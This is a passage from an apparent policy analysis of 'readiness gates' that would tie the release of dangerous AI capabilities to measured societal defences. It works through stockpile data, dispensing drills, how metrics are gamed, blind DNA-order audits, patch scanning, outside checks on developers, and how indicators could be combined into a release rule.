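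A worker can clean a reusable respirator and wear it for months, so five million of them, with spare filters, would protect the workforce for far longer than 100 million disposable ones. A gate that counted respirators rather than days of protection would therefore favour the disposable ones.

### Known and unknown pathogens

From 2015 to 2021, the US government committed about $4.8 billion, excluding emergency COVID-19 money, to buying supplies for its Strategic National Stockpile. About three quarters of that was for supplies against anthrax and smallpox, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

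Such purchases protect against a short list of threats. A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise parts of a particular pathogen, and an antibiotic that kills anthrax bacteria does nothing against a virus. But certain anthrax drugs also work against plague and tularemia, and the United States used smallpox vaccine in the mpox outbreak of 2022. Stocks against the worst known agents may also push an attacker towards another that is less deadly or harder to make.

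An attacker can choose a pathogen that a stockpile doesn't cover. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, citing a RAND paper, notes that more than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans and that defenders have to prepare for all of them as well as for engineered ones. Most would make poor weapons, so an attacker's real choice is much narrower. But someone who knows that a country has plenty of smallpox vaccine can still pick another virus, or try to alter smallpox so that the vaccine works less well. An AI model that helps design genomes could make both easier. The number of smallpox doses is therefore a poor measure of how a country would cope with an engineered or unknown agent. Even for threats that officials had identified, GAO found five types of countermeasure on the 2021 list for which no treatment was available to buy.

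A respirator filters particles whatever pathogen they carry. It has to fit, people have to know when to put it on, and it doesn't help someone already infected or protect against diseases spread by insects. But it would work against a new airborne pathogen on the first day, before a vaccine existed. A release gate for models with general skill in designing pathogens should therefore count protective equipment first. Stocks against a named pathogen should count only if the model makes that pathogen easier to produce.

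### The respirators of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of this kind, because the virus was new and airborne. In December 2019 the US stockpile held 12.6 million N95 respirators. During the pandemic, officials set goals for a 90-day supply of each item. Dividing each goal by 90 gives the implied daily use, and dividing the earlier stock by that daily use gives the number of days it would have lasted.

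| Item | Stock in December 2019 | 90-day goal set later | Days of supply, December 2019 | Days of supply, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 300 million | 3.8 | 188 |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 400 million | 6.9 | 93 |
| Gowns | 4.8 million | 265 million | 1.6 | 27 |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.5 billion | 0.3 | 86 |

Hospitals had their own supplies and could buy more, so these figures show only how long the federal stock would have lasted by itself. Most of the protective equipment dated from the response to the 2009 flu pandemic. According to GAO, the health department made no purchases over $1 million of protective equipment for the stockpile from 2015 to 2019.

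Much of the equipment was therefore about ten years old when hospitals needed it. Elastic straps deteriorate with age, and a respirator that doesn't seal against the face gives much less protection. The official count covers respirators in warehouses and doesn't show how many arrived in usable condition. If half had been unusable, the supply would have lasted 1.9 days instead of 3.8.

In 2019, the United States might well have passed a gate based on money spent, but it would have failed one based on how many days its respirators would last. Officials told GAO that they had never designed the stockpile to supply the states through a long nationwide emergency. That is a fair defence of the people who ran it, but a gate for pandemic pathogens would depend on the stockpile to do that.

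The government committed about $5.5 billion of emergency funds to ventilators and protective equipment in 2020 and 2021, once the pandemic had begun. The stockpile held only 107 million N95s in October 2020 and had passed its goal of 300 million by February 2021, about a year into the pandemic. Part of the delay was deliberate, because officials postponed some deliveries so that hospitals could buy first. A gate should therefore compare the days of supply with the time factories need to catch up with demand, since the 90-day figure has no special merit if factories need 200 days.

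### What the United States discloses

In 2025 and 2026 the US government has published more about who should hold supplies than about how much they hold. ASPR, the agency that runs the national stockpile, explains in *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) that the federal stock concentrates on specialised products that are hard to buy elsewhere. State, local and tribal stockpiles are meant to be the first source of anything commercially available, including most protective equipment. ASPR offers them advice and some supplies, but they get no dedicated federal funding for stockpiling. A count of the federal stock alone would therefore miss much of the equipment that matters most against an unknown pathogen, and the amount available could differ greatly between states.

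The government has also begun to fill the reserve of drug ingredients that Merck is supplying. In 2022, officials cancelled an earlier attempt to add 25 ingredients to the national stockpile. The first ingredients for the new reserve arrived at the end of 2025, according to ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026), and they include those for antibiotics, painkillers and asthma drugs. BioSpace reports that the aim is a six-month supply and that the companies have kept many terms of their contributions private. Such a reserve could keep ordinary hospital care going in a pandemic, but none of these ingredients is aimed at a new virus.

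The government withholds the types and amounts of many countermeasures in the national stockpile. GAO therefore wrote two versions of its 2022 report, a confidential one in August and a public one in October that left out these details. The public version still gives the main result, which is that in July 2021 the stockpile contained most of the recommended types of countermeasure, but less than the recommended amount of most of them.

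Officials blamed the budget for the stockpile's shortfalls. The health department estimated that it would need $1.8 billion in 2022 to maintain the stockpile and add newly developed products, but Congress provided $845 million. One official told GAO that reaching every recommended quantity would cost billions of dollars more each year.

Part of the cost of a stockpile is replacing what expires. One anthrax vaccine lasts four years and a smallpox pill seven, although tests sometimes allow officials to extend the date. Keeping a constant supply of that vaccine means replacing about a quarter of it every year. A stockpile is therefore an awkward condition for releasing a model's weights, because the weights stay public forever, while the stock that justified the release can expire within a few years if a later government stops paying to replace it. The condition should include funded contracts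 for replacement as well as a full stockpile.

The targets can also change. In 2020 the health department raised the recommended quantities for three types of countermeasure, and a year later it returned them to their earlier levels. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that they saw no clear rationale for these changes. If the release of an AI capability depended on stockpiles reaching 90% of the recommended quantity, a government could meet that condition by lowering the recommendation.

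### Canada's surplus

Canada's stockpile now has the opposite problem, with far more of most protective items than its own targets require. The auditor general examined it in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (2026), published in October. Rebel News' *Public Health Agency wrote off $331 million in supplies* (2026), from a conservative outlet hostile to the government, gives these figures from the audit for March 2026:

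| Item | Held | Target | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 162.5 million | 6 million | 2,708% |
| Ventilators | 10,679 | 1,060 | 1,007% |
| Gloves | 942 million | 94 million | 1,002% |
| Surgical masks | 208 million | 32 million | 650% |
| Gowns | – | – | 90% |
| Face shields | 1,200 | 1 million | 0.1% |

The last column averages about 900%, yet Canada had almost no face shields. A release gate should therefore be based on the item in shortest supply, because a surplus of gloves can't make up for a shortage of face shields.

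The respirator target also seems questionable. At two a day, six million respirators would last 500,000 workers six days. The target may be low because provinces keep their own supplies, but a score of 2,708% reflects the low target more than it reflects Canada's safety. According to Rebel News' *Liberal MP shrugs as PHAC writes off $331 million*, the auditor found that the agency in charge had no assessment of need for 80% of its medical equipment.

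Much of the surplus is too old to use. According to committee evidence published by the Government of Canada, the stockpile contained about 84 million expired items, nearly all of them protective equipment, and officials can't send out expired medical devices. Even if every expired item were a respirator, about 78.5 million usable ones would remain. But the auditor expects about 75% of the protective equipment to have expired by March 2027. The agency wrote off C$331 million of supplies in the year to March 2026, which CityNews' *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (2026) also reports. If Canada doesn't replace what it needs, it could enter the next pandemic with equipment bought for the previous one, as the United States did last time.

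A stock against a named pathogen can disappear even faster. After buying 500,000 doses of avian flu vaccine, Canada's public health agency worked out that it needed 300,000 and would keep 200,000 in reserve. It bought another 370,000 as a precaution in March 2025, according to Narcity's *Auditor general reports on avian flu vaccines, First Nations funding* (2026). This brought it to 174% of its planned stock. All the doses expired in February 2026, 95% of them unused. Unused vaccine isn't necessarily wasted, because it serves as insurance. But a stock that would have comfortably passed a release gate fell to zero in less than a year without an outbreak.

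### Hours to dispense

Stocks help only if they reach people in time. Doctors can often cure anthrax if they treat it early, but late treatment can mean severe illness or death. In the United States, the national stockpile sends supplies to states, cities and tribes, which must then distribute them. GovAlpha's *Public Health Preparedness*, a repost of a GAO summary, reports that delays occurred during COVID-19 and mpox because local governments weren't sure how to request supplies or whom to ask. Some tribal officials also had trouble finding facilities to receive and store the supplies.

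Drills can measure how quickly this part works. Organisers time the delivery from the warehouse to the sites where people collect medicine, and count how many people each site serves in an hour. Suppose a city of one million wants to give everyone antibiotics within 48 hours of deciding to. It has 50 sites, and each serves 500 people an hour in drills.

| Delivery to sites | Sites open | Share reached in 48 hours | Hours to reach everyone |
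|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50 | 90% | 52 |
| 24 hours | 50 | 60% | 64 |
| 12 hours | 25 | 45% | 92 |
| 24 hours | 25 | 30% | 104 |

The warehouse has a million courses in every row, so the city would get full marks each time on an indicator based on stock. Opening the other 25 sites would help residents more than buying another million courses.

A drill measures speed better than it measures the share of people reached. Volunteers arrive when asked, but in a real attack some staff would stay at home and some residents would have no way to travel. Records from real vaccination campaigns are better evidence of whom a city fails to reach, though frightened people may respond differently.

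American states and cities already run exercises that could supply some of these figures. They received almost $900 million in federal preparedness funding in 2024, on condition that they run exercises and report the results. But GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that the federal health department does not collect or analyse information on whether states and cities have the abilities its guidance describes, such as providing mass medical care. The department used to require an annual self-assessment, but dropped it from the 2024 funding rules to reduce paperwork. CDC officials also argued that the information is hard to standardise because places face different threats.

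A gate could avoid much of that difficulty by setting every city the same task, such as the 48-hour one above. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already requires yearly reports from places that receive its preparedness grants, and the health department has accepted GAO's recommendation to collect this kind of information. Self-reports would be weaker evidence than timed drills, but they could be used to decide where to send observers.

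### Publishing the numbers

Outsiders can check a gate only if they can see the numbers behind it, but those numbers may also help an attacker. If a government published a list of the drugs it lacked, attackers could use it to choose a pathogen. Canadian officials gave a similar reason for refusing to name a drug they had lost to a faulty freezer. A spokesperson told CityNews that the information could "expose sensitive operational details" about how the country prepares. The concern has some basis, since officials told members of parliament that a foreign national had been interested in getting into the stockpile's warehouse but had not succeeded, according to CityNews' *Feds say $20M loss at emergency stockpile was caused by open freezer* (2026).

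Secrecy can also hide bad management. The same stockpile had lost C$20 million of medicine in December 2024 because a freezer door was open, and officials didn't name that drug either. Inspectors had identified problems with freezer space, maintenance and temperature monitoring in 2022 and 2023, but nobody fixed them in time. Those findings could have been published without naming any drug. At a committee hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, the MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas asked how Parliament could have real control over the stockpile when the government justified major losses on national security grounds. An AI developer would face the same difficulty in deciding whether a stockpile met the conditions for releasing a dangerous capability.

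The case for secrecy is much weaker for respirators. Knowing that a country has few of them might encourage an attacker to use an airborne pathogen, but it wouldn't help the attacker choose which one, because the shortage weakens the defence against all of them. The United States and Canada have both published totals for respirators while withholding details about drugs. Respirators, the equipment most useful against an unknown pathogen, are therefore also the easiest to include in a public gate. Governments can publish the number of usable respirators, their expiry dates and the days of supply without revealing where they are stored.

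For drugs and vaccines, a government could let an auditor with security clearance inspect the stock and publish only whether it meets the target. GAO's two versions of its 2022 report come close to this. According to GAO, Congress also gets a yearly review comparing the stock with the recommended quantities, so people outside the agency that manages the stock already see the numbers. Publishing that the stock falls short would tell attackers that some gap exists, but not which pathogen to use.

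If an auditor publicly confirms that a stockpile meets its target, that means little when the target is too low. The government should therefore publish how it sets its targets, including how many people it plans to treat and for how long, even if it keeps the names of the drugs secret. Other countries would still have to trust an auditor they didn't appoint, although a released model could put their people at risk too.

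## Whether the numbers can be audited and protected from gaming

Most of the figures behind a readiness gate would come from people who gain or lose by them. If a patching rate decides when a company may sell its best model, a few percentage points can be worth a lot of money, and some people will want the rate to stay low.

### Who reports, and what they gain

| Party | What it would report | Gain if defences look strong | Gain if they look weak |
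|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the gated model | Flaws found, reported and patched | It can release the model | Little, unless it prefers to sell only to vetted customers |
| Software vendors | Memory-safe share of code, dates of fixes | Sales and reputation | Public money for rewriting old code |
| DNA suppliers | Orders screened and refused | Certification, and the customers who require it | Subsidies for screening |
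| Governments | Stockpiles and results of drills | Political credit, perhaps deterrence | Bigger budgets, or a reason to keep out a foreign model |
| Rival developers | Flaws that their own models find | Little, unless the gate covers them too | A competitor's product stays off the market |

Campaigners who oppose a release would also gain from weak figures, and some of them may run the tests that produce those figures.

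A rival can keep a gate shut by reporting genuine flaws. The hypothetical gate described earlier requires 80% of serious flaws to be patched after 90 days. Suppose maintainers have patched 800 of 1,000, and a rival uses its own flaw-finding model to send 200 more genuine reports to neglected projects. If those flaws are still unpatched 90 days later and nothing else has changed, the share falls to 800 of 1,200, or 67%. The rival has broken no rule, and its reports arguably serve the public. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the batch of flaws in advance, but flaws found later would then not count.

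DNA suppliers and volunteer maintainers gain nothing directly from a model's release, so they are more trustworthy on this point than the developer. That changes if the developer offers them a bonus for reaching the target.

### Four ways a measure can fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can see only a measure *M*, and accepts any state of the world in which *M* reaches a threshold. A readiness gate has the same form, with *G* as society's real ability to withstand an attack.

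*Regressional* failure can happen without cheating. If *M* equals *G* plus random error, the highest scores will include a lot of lucky error. Suppose 100 DNA suppliers each catch 80% of dangerous orders, and an auditor sends each supplier ten such orders. About 11 suppliers will catch all ten by chance, and a gate that treated them as perfect would overrate them by 20 percentage points. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because an auditor who knows how noisy a test is can mark down the best scores to compensate.

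The harm from the error depends on how often the error is very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is weak when errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher measure goes with a worse result among the top scores. Canada's 2,708% of its respirator target is an extreme score of this kind.

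*Extremal* failure happens when people push a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Cutting the time to patch from 60 days to 14 probably makes a hospital safer, but cutting it further to four hours might not, because staff would have to skip the tests that catch faulty updates.

In *causal* failure, the regulator's action breaks the link between measure and goal. Teams that write in memory-safe languages today may also be the ones with the time and money to test carefully, which may explain some of their good record. If a government pays to convert old C code automatically, the memory-safe share will rise among teams that lack that time and money. The rule-based translators described earlier would also leave most of the memory errors in place.

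*Adversarial* failure comes from other people pursuing their own ends. A health ministry that must hold a 90-day supply of respirators on 31 December could borrow them from distributors for the week of the count. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A gate that counted patched flaws could similarly encourage vendors to ship more trivial bugs and then fix them.

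The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be much use. That seems right for a release gate, because borrowing respirators, breeding cobras and falsifying a spreadsheet call for different countermeasures. Evidence about how people behave when given targets is more helpful than the label.

### English hospitals under targets

The best-documented case of gaming is the English health service in the early 2000s. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each hospital and ambulance trust (a local NHS organisation), based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of poorly rated trusts risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the results.

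The reported share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. According to official figures, almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission by March 2003. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%.

Patients remembered it differently. In 2004/05 the official share seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been. Some may have misjudged the time. But Bevan and Hood also collected many examples of gaming, and most have a close equivalent at a readiness gate:

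| What trusts did | The equivalent at a gate |
|---|---|
| Recorded ambulance response times of just over eight minutes as just under | A company enters a repair from day 15 as day 14 |
| Classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening | Maintainers rate fewer flaws as serious |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours | A vendor holds back a fix until its customers are ready to install it |
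| Brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measured period | A city borrows staff for an announced drill |
| Cancelled follow-up appointments, which had no target | Maintainers fix the flaws that count and neglect the rest |

The last of these seriously harmed patients at one large hospital. Over two years, 25 of them lost their sight after the hospital delayed follow-up eye appointments to meet its target for new ones.

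Estimates of how many trusts gamed the figures vary. Inspectors found "corrected" response times at a third of ambulance trusts. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Nobody audited the data systematically, which Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole". They suggest that central government may have preferred not to look, because it too wanted to report success. They conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real. Some of it surely was, given the contrast with the rest of the United Kingdom and a rise in patient satisfaction. Anyone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI capability would need to know how much of the reported progress in defence was real.

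Bevan and Hood also describe two habits of Soviet factory managers that could affect a gate whose level changes over time. Planners set next year's target from this year's output, so a wise director produced 105% of the plan but never 125%. A ministry that expects the required stockpile to rise from 90 days to 120 has the same reason not to exceed 90. Organisations already doing better than a target may also let their performance slip towards it, so a company that now patches in five days could slow down under a 14-day gate.

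### The World Bank's ranking

An outside body can collect the figures in place of the people being measured, but it may have interests of its own. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Broome describes how governments gamed the rankings from their introduction in 2005, and reports that Bank staff raised concerns about possible manipulation in June 2020 and that the Bank suspended the report that August.

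The Bank then hired lawyers to investigate. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* (2021) notes that Saudi Arabia had been the top improver of 2020. *A Landmark Victory*, by the Oakland Institute, which had campaigned against the ranking, quotes the investigators' finding that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, applied pressure to raise China's position. The Bank was then hoping for a larger Chinese contribution to its capital. Georgieva denied the findings, according to Antara News' *Ditemukan kebusukan dalam peringkat Doing Business Bank Dunia*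 (2021). The World Bank (2021) ended *Doing Business* on 16 September, the day after the lawyers submitted their findings.

A gate's auditor would be in the Bank's position if it depended on contributions from AI companies, or from governments that want a capability released. It would also help if the auditor published the raw results, so that others could recalculate the score.

### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

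Governments and outside experts both score health preparedness. Under the International Health Regulations, governments send the World Health Organization an annual assessment of their own capacities. They can also invite a Joint External Evaluation, in which a country first scores itself and visiting experts then question the scores. Comparing the annual reports with the external scores gives only a rough measure of how much governments overrate themselves, because the two exercises ask somewhat different questions and often take place in different years. The external evaluation is also voluntary, so the governments with the most to hide can decline it. A gate that accepted questionnaires from officials, one of the data sources Gandhi and colleagues suggest, would need compulsory visits to a random selection of countries.

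A preparedness score can be wrong even if nobody falsifies it. The Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile from public information, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries in 2019. Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans and over 200,000 people in Britain. New Zealand, ranked 35th, had almost no excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. The index measured laws, plans and facilities, but a high score did not show that leaders would use them well or that the public would cooperate. A country could also score highly while its national stockpile held less than four days' supply of respirators.

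This is a failure of validity, meaning the index may not have measured what people took it to measure. In a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) found no meaningful link between the index and infection or fatality rates after adjusting for factors such as age. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

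The index has defenders. Its makers warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only about 40 out of 100. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a Predictor of COVID-19 Excess Mortality*, argue that simple comparisons of scores with reported deaths are unfair because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and count their dead more completely. Using estimates of excess deaths and adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of these researchers had helped to create the index, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the adjustment wrong.

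Even if countries that rank higher on the index do better on average, it would be a poor basis for deciding when to release a dangerous AI capability. That decision depends on whether a particular level of defence is enough, and even the top-ranked country can do badly. A more thorough audit wouldn't have helped, because the problem was what the index left out.

### How many blind orders are enough

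A blind test avoids many of these problems because the supplier doesn't know which order is the test and so can't give it special care. It also measures effectiveness directly and requires fewer orders than one might expect.

Suppose testers place *n* dangerous-looking but safe orders and the suppliers catch every one. If the true detection rate were *d*, the chance of that happening would be *d*<sup>*n*</sup>. For *d* = 95% and *n* = 59 the chance is 4.8%. A clean run of 59 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Showing 99% takes 299 orders. If the testers decide beforehand to allow one miss, they need more:

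| Detection rate to be shown | Orders, no misses allowed | Orders, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Failure is much quicker to establish. In the MIT test described earlier, only two of 38 suppliers stopped the order. If those suppliers were a random sample, the result rules out a detection rate above about 16% for that kind of order, again with 95% confidence.

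All these figures are valid only if testers draw orders at random, and independently, from everything the gate is supposed to cover. Sending the same sequence to one supplier 59 times is closer to one test than to 59, because its software will probably give the same answer each time. Many suppliers may also use the same software, in which case a new kind of AI-redesigned sequence could get past all of them.

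An average can hide a few very bad suppliers, so an auditor might want to show 95% for each one separately. With 200 suppliers, that would take 59 orders to each, or 11,800 in total. At the prices given earlier for gene-length orders, the test would cost $0.8 million to $2.5 million, plus staff, which is a small sum for an industry that spends billions on a single data centre.

The guarantee no longer holds if the test can be repeated until suppliers pass. Suppliers with a true rate of exactly 95% have a 4.8% chance of passing one test of 59 orders. If the auditor tests every month and a single pass allows the release, they have a 45% chance of passing at least once in a year. The rule should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance or require several consecutive passes.

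### Scans, drills, secrecy and penalties

Auditors can check patching with something similar to a blind order. A scanner can contact every public address on the internet, see which servers reply, and often read the software version from the reply. Repeating this each day for the same servers would produce a survival curve, showing the share still unpatched over time, without relying on the owners' records. A random sample of about 385 servers is enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points.

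Scanning doesn't reach machines inside a company's network, including most desktop computers and much industrial equipment. Version numbers can also mislead. Some Linux distributors fix a flaw without changing the version number, so a safe server looks vulnerable. A PaperCut server with only the first patch looked safe but was still vulnerable. Owners can block the scanner too, so the auditor should record a server that disappears from the scan as "unknown" rather than repaired.

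For stockpiles and their distribution sites, the equivalent is an unannounced drill. The hospitals that brought in extra staff for the measured period could do so because they knew the dates. An auditor could choose five of a city's 50 sites on the morning of the test and ask them to open. Visits also produce information that nobody thought to ask for. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip-off from staff.

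Bevan and Hood's main proposal is to make targets less predictable. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. A gate could publish ten measures and draw three by public lottery after the reporting period ends. If a government had improved only three of the ten, there would be a 1 in 120 chance that the lottery chose exactly those.

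Developers and defenders need to know what level of defence they must reach. If that level were secret, a company couldn't decide whether to pay for more patching or wait, and it would reasonably suspect the regulator of inventing the level afterwards. It seems better to publish the level and the method for measuring it, and keep secret only which suppliers, servers and sites the auditor will test.

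Penalties have to be large when detection is rare. If auditors catch one false report in 20, it takes a fine of more than $20 million to deter a firm that gains $1 million by lying. An earlier release might be worth far more than that to an AI developer, so blocking its model releases for a fixed period would probably be a stronger deterrent. But the 2002 spot checks found honest error much more often than fraud, and heavy penalties for every mistake would teach people to hide their mistakes. In 2000, St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended it. A good rule would treat that kind of disclosure leniently.

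### Which indicators an outsider can check

Ranked by how well someone can check them without permission from the party measured, the four indicators come out as follows.

| Rank | Indicator | What an outsider can check alone | What needs permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Synthesis screening | Whether suppliers stop blind orders | The share of all orders screened |
| 2 | Memory-safe languages | Every line of public code | Closed-source software |
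| 3 | Time to patch | Servers visible from the internet | Internal systems and repair records |
| 4 | Medical countermeasures | Published totals, for consistency | The stock itself and the speed of dispensing |

The top two places are debatable. Anyone can count lines of code for almost nothing, and two people using the same rules will get the same answer, whereas blind orders require money and legal cover. But ranking by convenience alone would be a mistake, because a blind order tests the defence itself, while a line count measures only one component of it. Screening also deserves its place only if the gate uses blind orders. The figure people usually propose, the share of orders screened, would rank near the bottom because the data is in private order books.

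Stockpiles are the hardest measure to audit. Governments publish some totals, but auditors can't count respirators without access to the warehouse, and a drill needs the cooperation of the city it tests.

### Checking what the developer does

Similar doubts apply to the AI companies. The blog Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check the dates of Anthropic's training delay, and it extends this objection to the company's 14-day wait. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to check the wait, and the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. Tech Trenches does accept that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus in October, and the legal risk of making a false statement there makes the disclosure more credible.

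Amodei has conceded part of the problem, writing in his September essay about Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). To address this, he proposed embedded evaluators in the same essay, and he reported that Anthropic had begun working with them by November.

How much evaluators can see is in dispute. thezvi welcomes the commitment but says the companies, partly to protect their intellectual property, haven't given evaluators the full access they promised. According to Tech Trenches, when METR studied the pace of research inside Anthropic from August to October, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even if evaluators see everything, when they can't publish the evidence, the public has reason for confidence only if it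 already trusts them.

A readiness gate would reduce this dependence, because anyone can scan servers or order DNA without asking the developer. The developer would still have to supply some inputs, such as the full list of flaws its model has found and the time the model needs to turn a new patch into a working attack. Embedded evaluators could check both. They would need income that didn't depend on their findings and the right to report whether the gate's conditions were met, even if the supporting details stayed confidential.

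## Turning the indicators into a release rule

Auditors can establish how good a defence is, but a release rule also has to specify how good it must be. A patched share of 80% may be enough if few people attack, but far too low if a new model lets thousands more try.

### How much gets through

An attack often has to get past several layers of defence. For a single layer, the share of attacks stopped is coverage times effectiveness (*c* × *e*), and the rest pass. If the layers work independently of each other, then

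share that passes every layer = (1 − *c*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *c*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>) × …

Suppose owners have patched 90% of the servers on the internet before an attack arrives, and the patch works on 90% of those. Patching alone then lets through 19% of attacks (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Suppose also that filters for suspicious traffic protect 60% of servers and stop half of the attacks on those servers. Filters alone let through 70% of attacks (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). Together, the two layers let through 13.3% (0.19 × 0.70).

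That multiplication assumes that owners install filters without regard to whether they patch. In practice a bank with a good security team probably does both, and a small clinic does neither. The result depends on where the filters are:

| Where the filters are | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| On unpatched servers first | 11.5% |
| Spread at random | 13.3% |
| Only on patched servers | 16% |
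| Only on patched servers, stopping only attacks that the patch would stop anyway | 19% |

Coverage and effectiveness are the same in every row, yet in the last one the filters add nothing.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, which can handle such overlaps. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. For example, "the owner has a security team" could feed into both patching and filtering, so nobody would have to assume that the two are independent. Jackson and colleagues designed their network to estimate the risk from an AI model, with phishing as the worked case, but the method would suit defences equally well. Experts would still have to guess any probabilities for which there is no data.

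To get from this formula to a required level, someone has to choose how many successful attacks to tolerate. One natural choice is no more than before the release. Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year and 40% succeed, so four succeed. If the release triples the attempts to 30, the success rate has to fall to 13.3% to keep the number at four. The two layers above achieve this if they are independent, but 5.7 attacks succeed if the layers coincide completely. A regulator might accept 5.7 because the model does a lot of good elsewhere, but that is a value judgement that can't be derived from the indicators.

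Nobody appears to have measured most of the inputs, including the number of serious attempts each year, how many more a given model would cause, how far the layers overlap, and what share of attackers know where the gaps are. Blind orders of DNA have tested coverage and effectiveness together, but only for a few sequences. Qualys's data provide a rough figure for patching. Owners had patched only about 12% of instances when CISA listed the flaw as exploited. If nine in ten of those patches worked, patching alone would let through 89% of attacks, compared with 19% in the example.

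The forecasts about defences built into companies' own cyber thresholds are no more precise. According to Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's "High" level covers models that can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". If most water companies are less well defended than that, a model below the threshold could still do great damage.

Early evidence from a disaster can mislead a regulator about what level of preparedness to require. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with Covid-19 deaths per head in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). A regulator who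 used only the first months of data to set a biological gate would have concluded that preparedness was harmful.

### Averages, minimums and judgement

Suppose an auditor scores each of four defences from 0 (absent) to 1 (as good as the rule requires). The regulator could average the scores or require a minimum for each. A compromise is to use the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together.

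| Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.3 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With an average, a country that fully meets three of four defences but lacks the fourth entirely scores 0.75, the same as a country that is fairly good at all four. The geometric mean falls to zero when a defence is absent but drops much less when one is merely weak, so a gate set at 0.7 would open with one defence at 30% of its required level and the other three fully met. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that both methods let a surplus in one place make up for a deficit in another, and it recommends other methods where that is unacceptable.

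Real scores hide gaps in the same way. NTI's *Risky Business* blog points out that the United States came first in the Global Health Security Index with 83.5 out of 100, but scored zero for public confidence in government and ranked 175th of 195 countries for access to healthcare.

An average also needs weights, which can change the result as much as the data do. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on technological achievement, using the same figures with several ways of setting weights. South Korea comes fifth when all the indicators count equally, and second when experts derive the weights by comparing the indicators in pairs. A developer that wanted a gate to open would therefore have good reason to argue for weights that favoured opening it.

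Requiring a minimum for every indicator isn't always right either. If every attack has to pass the same layers, strength in one makes up for weakness in another, since a perfect first layer makes the second unnecessary. This doesn't hold when the defences guard different routes. A supplier that refuses every dangerous order does nothing about a benchtop machine that prints whatever its owner asks for. It therefore makes sense to multiply the attacker's chances of getting past each layer on a route, then judge the whole defence by the worst route. If 13% of attempts succeed by mail order and 80% by benchtop machine, an informed attacker will choose the machine and have an 80% chance of success, although the average of the two routes is 47%.

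In practice there is a case for minimums even along a single route, because so little is known about how the layers overlap. But with minimums, one slow sector or country can hold up a release for everybody, and measurement error can block a release even when every defence is good enough. If all four defences meet their minimums and each audit independently has a 90% chance of confirming it, all four audits succeed only 66% of the time.

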